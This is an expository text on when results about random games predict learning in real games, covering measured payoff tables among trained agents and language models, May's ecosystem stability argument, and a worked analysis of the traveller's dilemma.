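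Ryan Porter, Eugene Nudelman and Yoav Shoham used GAMUT to test an algorithm that searches small supports first. It competed well with the Lemke-Howson algorithm because games in most families have an equilibrium with a small support. The hardest games they tested were Gaussian ones with strongly negative Γ. This agrees with Berg and Weigt's calculation that, as Γ approaches −1, equilibria become fewer and the share of actions they use rises towards one half, which is also the share with the most supports to search. At N = 50, there are 2,500 pairs of single actions but about 1.6 × 10^28 pairs of 25-action supports.

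Structure can also make a game too easy to be a useful test of algorithms that compute approximate equilibria. Many GAMUT games, for example, have pure equilibria or good approximate equilibria that are easy to find.

### Trained agents and differences in skill

Researchers can also measure a payoff table instead of assuming one. The survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) describes the core idea of this method as simulating play and building a game from the results. Each action in that game is a complete strategy or a trained agent, and each payoff is the average result when two of them play each other.

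In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) built payoff tables for games such as Tic-Tac-Toe, Connect Four and Go on a 3-by-3 board, with about 1,000 agents in each table. They varied how far ahead the agents searched, and included some that tried to lose. To separate skill from style, they found the equilibrium of each table, set aside the agents in its support as the first cluster, and repeated this with the rest. In the games that people play, the clusters were small among the strongest and weakest agents and largest in between, like a spinning top. Agents of middling skill have many styles that beat one another in cycles, while the strongest agents have few styles.

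A random symmetric zero-sum game has a different shape, with the largest cluster at the top. Brandl showed that the first cluster contains half the actions on average. The payoffs among the remaining actions don't affect which actions are in that cluster, so the remaining actions form a new random game, and the next cluster contains half of them on average. With 1,000 actions, the clusters have about 500, 250 and 125 members, and so on. Colonel Blotto, in which players divide tokens between regions, is closer to this pattern. Czarnecki and colleagues found that its clusters keep growing as play gets stronger.

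The structure of a payoff table depends as much on which agents are included as on the game's rules. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that if each player can send the other n bits of information through their moves before the result is settled, then for any pattern of wins, draws and losses, some set of 2^n strategies produces it. The strategies are numbered, and each player uses early moves to signal their strategy's number, reads the opponent's number, and then plays towards the result that the pattern prescribes for that pair. In Tic-Tac-Toe, any pattern can be produced among 47 strategies, including a random one. Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Nobody trying to win would play this way, so tables of competent agents don't include such strategies.

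Omidshafiei, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) give an example of this selection in *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games*. Seven versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, formed a perfect ranking, in which each version beat all those below it. If coin tosses had decided every pairing, the chance of this would have been one in 416. But a wider sample of strategies for 3-by-3 Go contained strong cycles. The researchers caution that developers trained the AlphaGo agents to win, not to reveal the structure of the game.

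These agents are old by AI standards, but human play shows a similar pattern. *JiangJun* (2023) used more than 10,000 online games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess) to build a payoff table between groups of players, and found the most cycles among groups of medium strength.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) measures how much skill explains by splitting each payoff in a symmetric zero-sum game into two parts. If f_i is the average payoff of strategy i against all the others, the skill part when i meets j is f_i − f_j, and the rest is cyclic. In a random Gaussian table, the skill part accounts for only 2/N of the variance on average, because it has N − 1 free numbers and the table has N(N − 1)/2. With 1,000 strategies that is 0.2 per cent, so knowing each strategy's average payoff would hardly help predict which strategy beats which.

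How much skill decides matches also affects whether learning makes progress. Czarnecki and colleagues kept a group of agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest with the weakest available agent that beat the group on average. In the measured games, small groups cycled, while groups above a critical size converged to the strongest agents in almost every experiment. A single agent was enough if skill alone decided every match, but no group was large enough in a purely cyclic game.

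### Low rank and similar actions

Measured tables may also depend on only a few underlying traits. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) splits payoff tables into "disc games", in which each agent is a point (u, v) in a plane and earns uv′ − vu′ against an agent at (u′, v′). The agents form a perfect ranking if they lie on a straight line, and the game is purely cyclic if their positions average to zero. In Kuhn poker, a simple three-card game, the two axes correspond to honesty and scepticism in betting.

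The number of disc games the table needs is half its rank. A random table with 1,000 actions needs 500, and the largest accounts for only about 0.8 per cent of the variance. A table of low rank has much simpler equilibria. If the rank is r, a player's mixture affects the opponent only through r averages, and by Carathéodory's theorem, at most r + 1 of the actions in the mixture are enough to reproduce them. A single disc game has rank 2, so it always has an equilibrium in which each player uses at most three actions, however many are available. A random zero-sum game requires each player to use about half of the available actions.

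A game is also effectively smaller when some of its actions are similar. Omidshafiei and colleagues added a second copy of Rock to rock-paper-scissors, and their method of grouping similar strategies recovered the original game. The method also sorted 888 agents for the video game StarCraft II into a few groups, which largely matched the agents' roles and stages of training.

Duplicate actions can greatly reduce the number of equilibria. Suppose a player's 100 actions are 20 different ones with five identical copies each, and payoffs are otherwise independent. If we ignore how players divide their weight among copies, the average number of equilibria falls from about 300 billion to about 110. Copies can still affect learning. At a fixed point of EWA, all copies of an action have the same probability, so when play is nearly uniform, an action with five copies gets almost five times the total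 weight of an action with one.

### Tables measured among language models

Since 2025, researchers have measured payoff tables among language models, with mixed evidence on whether skill or cycles dominate. *Who is a Better Player* (2025) tested models against one another at five board games and found cycles. The best model also varied from game to game. *Game Arena* (2026) found no cycles among eight models in 31,472 games of Werewolf, in which players try to identify hidden enemies. If a coin toss decided the winner of each pairing, a table of eight players would have no cycles about once in 6,700 attempts.

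The number of matches may explain part of this difference. *Who is a Better Player* decided each pairing by the best of three matches. Three equally strong players would form a cycle a quarter of the time by chance, so some of the cycles it found may be noise.

A ranking may also fail to carry over to new opponents. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) ranked agents that had learned a card game by playing one another, then tested 20 of them against two language models. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.12, which is indistinguishable from zero with 20 agents.

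Some studies give one model different instructions and treat each version as an action. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had neutral, deceptive and benevolent versions of Google's Gemma 3 play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The table gives the average payoff per round to the version on the left.

| | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
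|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| **Deceptive** | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| **Benevolent** | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

The benevolent version does best against every opponent, though only by 0.01 against the neutral one. Replicator dynamics therefore lead to an entirely benevolent population. When the researchers resampled their data 2,000 times, this outcome was stable in 70 per cent of the samples in which the agents could exchange messages.

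In a ninth of random 3-by-3 symmetric games, one action is a best response to all three actions, so finding such an action isn't strong evidence of structure on its own. Better evidence is that the average effects of each version and each opponent together account for 89 per cent of the variance in the table, compared with 50 per cent on average if the payoffs were independent. A version's payoff depends mostly on how well it does in general and how well others do against its opponent, and little on the particular pairing.

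The ranking depends on the game as well as the players. In a four-player game about maintaining a shared resource, a deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 7.13 per round, while the others earned 1.38 each. An agent in the prisoner's dilemma can punish a particular partner, but in the shared-resource game everyone benefits from the others' work.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) applied replicator dynamics to a payoff table for three agent types built on the model Kimi K2. In one of its games, the population moved towards the same type from nearly every starting mixture.

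Measured tables can also contain exact ties, which continuous ensembles rule out. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six language models played one another in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. Without any mechanism to support cooperation, all the models defected throughout. Every pairing in the prisoner's dilemma then gives both sides the same payoff, so every choice of models is an equilibrium and replicator dynamics leave any population unchanged. With mechanisms such as repeated play or binding contracts, the models behaved differently from one another, and replicator dynamics increased cooperation.

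## When a result about random games applies to a given game

Measured payoff tables often have structure that random ones lack. A researcher who wants to use results about random games to predict learning in a particular large game therefore needs a reason to expect that game to behave like a random one. Galla and Farmer offer one, writing that their results allow qualitative predictions for any given complicated two-player game because its payoff matrix is "a possible draw from an ensemble of random games".

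### From a possible draw to a typical one

Their argument has four steps:

1. Any payoff table could have come from the Gaussian ensemble.
2. The payoff correlation Γ and the players' learning parameters give the game a position on the stability diagram.
3. Most random games at that position behave alike.
4. The given game will therefore probably behave in the same way.

The first step is true but uninformative, because the normal distribution gives every possible payoff a positive density, so the ensemble excludes no payoff table. A table can be possible and still be unlike most of the others. For example, a fair coin tossed 1,000 times can land heads every time, but about 95 per cent of the possible sequences have between 469 and 531 heads.

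The same payoff table could also have been drawn from other ensembles, which can give different predictions. For example, when the correlation between the two players' payoffs is Γ = 0.2, whether best-response play usually finds a pure equilibrium of a large game depends on whether the players occasionally receive identical payoffs or each cell's payoffs are drawn from a bivariate Gaussian. Any table in which the two players' payoffs differ in every cell could have come from either ensemble.

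The second step requires measurement, and Γ is easier to measure than the memory-loss ratio α/β because a single large game contains many pairs of payoffs. If two players have 50 actions each, there are 2,500 pairs, and the standard error of Γ is at most about 0.02 if the cells are independent. But Γ and α/β may not be enough to determine which side of the stability boundary a game is on. In the many-player game of *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick game*, players' built-in preferences between their actions also move the boundary.

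The third step holds for only some properties. Galla and Farmer report that behaviour depends on the draw but becomes fairly consistent away from the stability boundary. *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick game* also reports that some finite games in the stable region stay volatile and some in the chaotic region converge, though both exceptions become rarer as players are added. Other properties vary between draws however large the game is. Even a very large game with independent payoffs has about a 63 per cent chance of having a pure equilibrium, so its position in the ensemble doesn't determine whether it has one.

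The fourth step is the weakest. How often a behaviour occurs in random games is a good forecast for a given game only if the process that produced that game resembles random drawing in the ways that matter for the behaviour. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021), in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex*, proved that replicator dynamics in matrix games can approximate arbitrary dynamical systems, so no short list of summary numbers can determine how learning goes in every game. Games that such a list fails to describe may be very rare in the Gaussian ensemble but common among the games people play.

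Galla and Farmer compare β/α to the Reynolds number, which engineers use to predict whether a flow will be smooth or turbulent. The Reynolds number at which turbulence begins depends on the shape of the surface. Flow in a pipe usually becomes turbulent at a few thousand, while flow over a flat plate does so at about 500,000, although the two numbers are defined using different lengths. Similarly, the critical α/β for a Gaussian table may differ from that for a table with a different arrangement of payoffs.

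### What maximum entropy justifies

The usual reason for choosing the Gaussian ensemble is maximum entropy. In the preprint of their paper, Pangallo and colleagues don't constrain how payoffs in different cells are related, so maximum entropy makes them independent.

That independence reflects what the modeller doesn't know. Suppose someone knows only that the average roll of a die is 3.5. Maximum entropy assigns each face a probability of 1/6, but a die that lands only on 1 and 6, equally often, also averages 3.5. The maximum entropy forecast is sensible for someone with no other information, but it isn't evidence that the die is fair.

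A modeller who suspects that a game has some structure should adjust the Gaussian forecast. With 100 actions each and independent payoffs, players who take turns choosing best responses reach a pure equilibrium about 17 per cent of the time, whereas in a potential game they always reach one. A modeller who thinks the two kinds of game are equally likely should put the chance at about 58 per cent.

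Pangallo and colleagues also describe the case Γ = 0 as sampling all possible games with equal probability. More exactly, all patterns of best responses are equally likely, and there are 10^20 of them when two players have ten actions each. Equal weights are appropriate for calculating the share of patterns that contain a cycle. Using that share to predict how often real games contain one requires assuming that real games are also spread evenly over the patterns.

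### May's random ecosystems

The model for this kind of reasoning is Robert May's 1972 paper *Will a large complex system be stable?* According to *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026), May wrote it partly to attack the prevailing view that ecosystems are complex because complexity helps keep them stable.

*Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) sets out May's assumptions. There are S species, and each pair interacts with probability C. The effects of species on one another are random, with mean zero and variance σ², and each species on its own returns to equilibrium at rate d. For large S, the random effects produce eigenvalues that fill a disc of radius σ√(SC), and self-regulation shifts the disc to the left by d. The equilibrium is therefore stable only if

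σ√(SC) < d.

With d = 1, σ = 0.3 and one in ten pairs of species interacting, the limit is about 111 species. The memory-loss threshold for games with many players and two actions each comes from the same kind of calculation, with forgetting in place of self-regulation.

Many large ecosystems have existed for a long time, so they are probably stable. Pangallo and colleagues conclude that real ecosystems are not typical members of May's ensemble. Ecologists are still trying to determine how they differ from it.

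Johnson, Domínguez-García and colleagues proposed one answer in *Trophic coherence determines food-web stability* (2014). A food web is coherent if its species fall into distinct levels and each predator eats prey from the level just below. They found that coherence predicts stability better than size or complexity does, and proved that a perfectly coherent web with equal interaction strengths is always stable to small disturbances. *Extinction drives emergent metastability in complex ecosystems* (2026) lists other proposed mechanisms, including variation between places and interactions among more than two species. It adds the randomness of individual births and deaths, and finds that this may help large communities persist.

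Evolution could also create structure that random interactions lack. *Unifying Theories in High-Dimensional Biology* (2025) reports preliminary work in which simulated communities start with random interactions and evolve. They stay diverse, but their interactions become highly structured in a consistent way. The review presents this as a response to biologists' common objection that ecosystems are not random.

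Random models have also had direct successes. *Randomness with constraints* (2025) argues that nobody can measure every interaction in a large ecosystem, so researchers should hold what they know fixed and draw the rest at random. Such models predicted abrupt changes in how large ecosystems behave, and experiments inspired by the prediction have found evidence of them. The case for random models is strongest in systems like this, where many unmeasured influences combine and no known process arranges them.

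### Typical or special

Ecologists knew from the start that large ecosystems persist, but for most large games nobody knows in advance whether the players' strategies settle. Pangallo and colleagues therefore describe two possibilities for games with many actions and opposed interests. Either real games of this kind are typical of the ensemble, in which case best-response cycles are common and equilibrium is a poor assumption about behaviour, or they are special and rarely have cycles, which needs explaining.

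The dilemma is useful but leaves out some possibilities. A game can be special in one respect and typical in another, and an unusual structure can make learning either more or less stable. Even if a game's best responses are typical, its players may use a learning rule unlike those Pangallo and colleagues tested.

A game may also be special for a simple reason. The preprint lists road traffic and internet routing among its examples of complicated and competitive games. But congestion games are potential games, and the published paper points out that most learning rules converge in potential games.

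Random games are easiest to justify as a null model, because this use doesn't require real games to be random. When each player has ten actions, only 2.7 per cent of Gaussian games have no best-response cycle at Γ = −0.7, compared with 39 per cent at Γ = 0. Suppose an analyst initially thinks that one game in ten has a design that prevents cycles and that the rest are random draws. If the analyst then finds that a game has no cycles, the probability that it has such a design should rise from 10 to about 80 per cent at Γ = −0.7, but only to 22 per cent at Γ = 0.

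A critic can reply that people select the games they play. Auction designers choose rules that lead to predictable bidding, and regulators change markets that work badly. Pangallo and colleagues accept this exception and limit their conclusion to games that nobody designed to be stable. For other games, they suggest using the ensemble of random games to measure the effect of design or selection.

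But selection doesn't always favour stability. People keep playing board games that they can't solve, and a stock exchange can serve its purpose while traders keep changing their strategies. A game may also match its intended design only approximately. Pangallo and colleagues mixed random games with potential games and calculated their predictor of non-convergence, which is zero for a game without cycles. At a mixing parameter of 0.8, where 1 gives an exact potential game, the predictor averaged 0.05 with three actions per player and 0.35 with 50. So being close to a class of games that always converge does not ensure that a large game will converge.

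### The traveller's dilemma

The traveller's dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu devised, is a large game with simple rules. An airline has lost identical suitcases belonging to two travellers, and each traveller claims a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. If the claims are equal, the airline pays both travellers that amount. Otherwise, the traveller with the lower claim receives that claim plus a $2 bonus, and the other receives the lower claim minus a $2 penalty. The figures below are original calculations from these rules, not published results.

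Each player has 99 actions, so the table has 9,801 cells. The best response to any claim above 2 is to claim one less. For example, a claim of 99 against 100 earns 101. Only 2 is a best response to itself, so the only equilibrium, pure or mixed, is for both players to claim 2.

To find the payoff correlation, let m be the lower claim in a cell. One player receives m + 2 and the other m − 2, unless the claims are equal. Over all the cells, m has a variance of 544.5 and the bonus or penalty has a variance of 4.0. The correlation is therefore

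(544.5 − 4.0) / (544.5 + 4.0) ≈ 0.986.

In the Gaussian ensemble, games with this Γ and 99 actions have about 47 pure equilibria on average.

This value of Γ overstates how far the players' interests coincide. Much of the correlation arises because a high claim by one player raises what the other can earn. Subtracting the column averages from Row's payoffs and the row averages from Column's lowers Γ to 0.36. Gaussian games with that Γ have about six pure equilibria on average.

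Another comparison randomly shuffles the game's own pairs of payoffs among the cells. This preserves the payoff distribution and the relation between the two payoffs in each pair, so it needs no Gaussian assumption.

| Game with 99 actions each | Average number of pure equilibria |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, Γ = 0.986 | about 47 |
| Gaussian, Γ = 0.36 | about 6 |
| Traveller's dilemma, payoff pairs shuffled | about 49 |
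| The same, with averages subtracted before shuffling | about 45 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 1 |

The shuffled games show that independence between cells is the assumption that fails. In a shuffled game, a cell with high payoffs for both players usually has unrelated, lower payoffs in the rest of its row and column, so neither player can gain by leaving it. In the real game, whenever both players make the same high claim, a player can earn slightly more by slightly undercutting the other, so none of these cells is an equilibrium.

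Assuming a Gaussian distribution causes a separate error. The adjusted correlation is only 0.36, but the two players' highest adjusted payoffs occur in the same cells, where both claims are high. Pure equilibria depend on the highest payoffs, so shuffling the adjusted pairs produces about 45 equilibria, compared with six from the Gaussian formula.

A result about learning in random games also fails to carry over to the traveller's dilemma. When players have long memories, random games with strongly positive Γ typically have many fixed points. With such memories, fixed points in the traveller's dilemma approach its only Nash equilibrium, so both players claim 2 nearly all the time at every fixed point. By contrast, the average payoff at a pure equilibrium of the shuffled game is about 94.

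### How to check a large game

The first check is to estimate Γ after subtracting from the payoffs the averages that don't affect best responses. A second useful check is whether the players' highest payoffs coincide, since this may not show up in Γ alone.

The second is to look for correlation within rows and columns. After subtracting the column averages from Row's payoffs, one can calculate the share of the remaining variance that depends only on Row's action. With 99 actions, this share is about 1 per cent on average if payoffs are independent, but it is 63 per cent in the traveller's dilemma. If the actions have a natural order, one can also calculate the correlation between Row's payoffs from neighbouring actions against the same action by the opponent. This should be near zero if payoffs are independent, but it is above 0.99 for neighbouring claims in the traveller's dilemma.

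The third check is to compare the game's behaviour with that of shuffled versions. For example, one could run a learning rule from 100 random starting points in the original game and in each of 199 shuffled versions, and record how often it settles. If the arrangement of the payoffs made no difference, the original would have only a one in 200 chance of settling more often than every shuffled version. Both players' payoffs in a cell must move together, because separating them would destroy the correlation between the players' payoffs. In a symmetric game, each off-diagonal cell must also move together with its mirror image, and diagonal cells must stay on the diagonal, or the shuffle would destroy the symmetry.

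Someone who knows every payoff can simulate learning in the original game directly and doesn't need an ensemble to predict the outcome. The shuffled versions still help explain the outcome, by separating the effect of how the payoffs are arranged from the effect of the payoffs themselves. An ensemble is most useful for prediction when measuring the whole table would be impractical. A random sample of 30 actions per player gives 900 cells, which is enough to estimate Γ with a standard error of about 0.03 if the cells are independent, and to detect strong correlation within rows and columns.

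The result of a shuffle test applies only to the behaviour tested. Players who take turns choosing best responses always reach an equilibrium in the traveller's dilemma, and usually do in its shuffled versions, so a test of convergence alone would show little unusual about the original game. But the path and the outcome are very different. Starting from a claim of 100, players in the original game take 98 replies to bring a claim down to 2, whereas players in a large two-player game with a random potential reach an equilibrium after about 1.7 moves on average.
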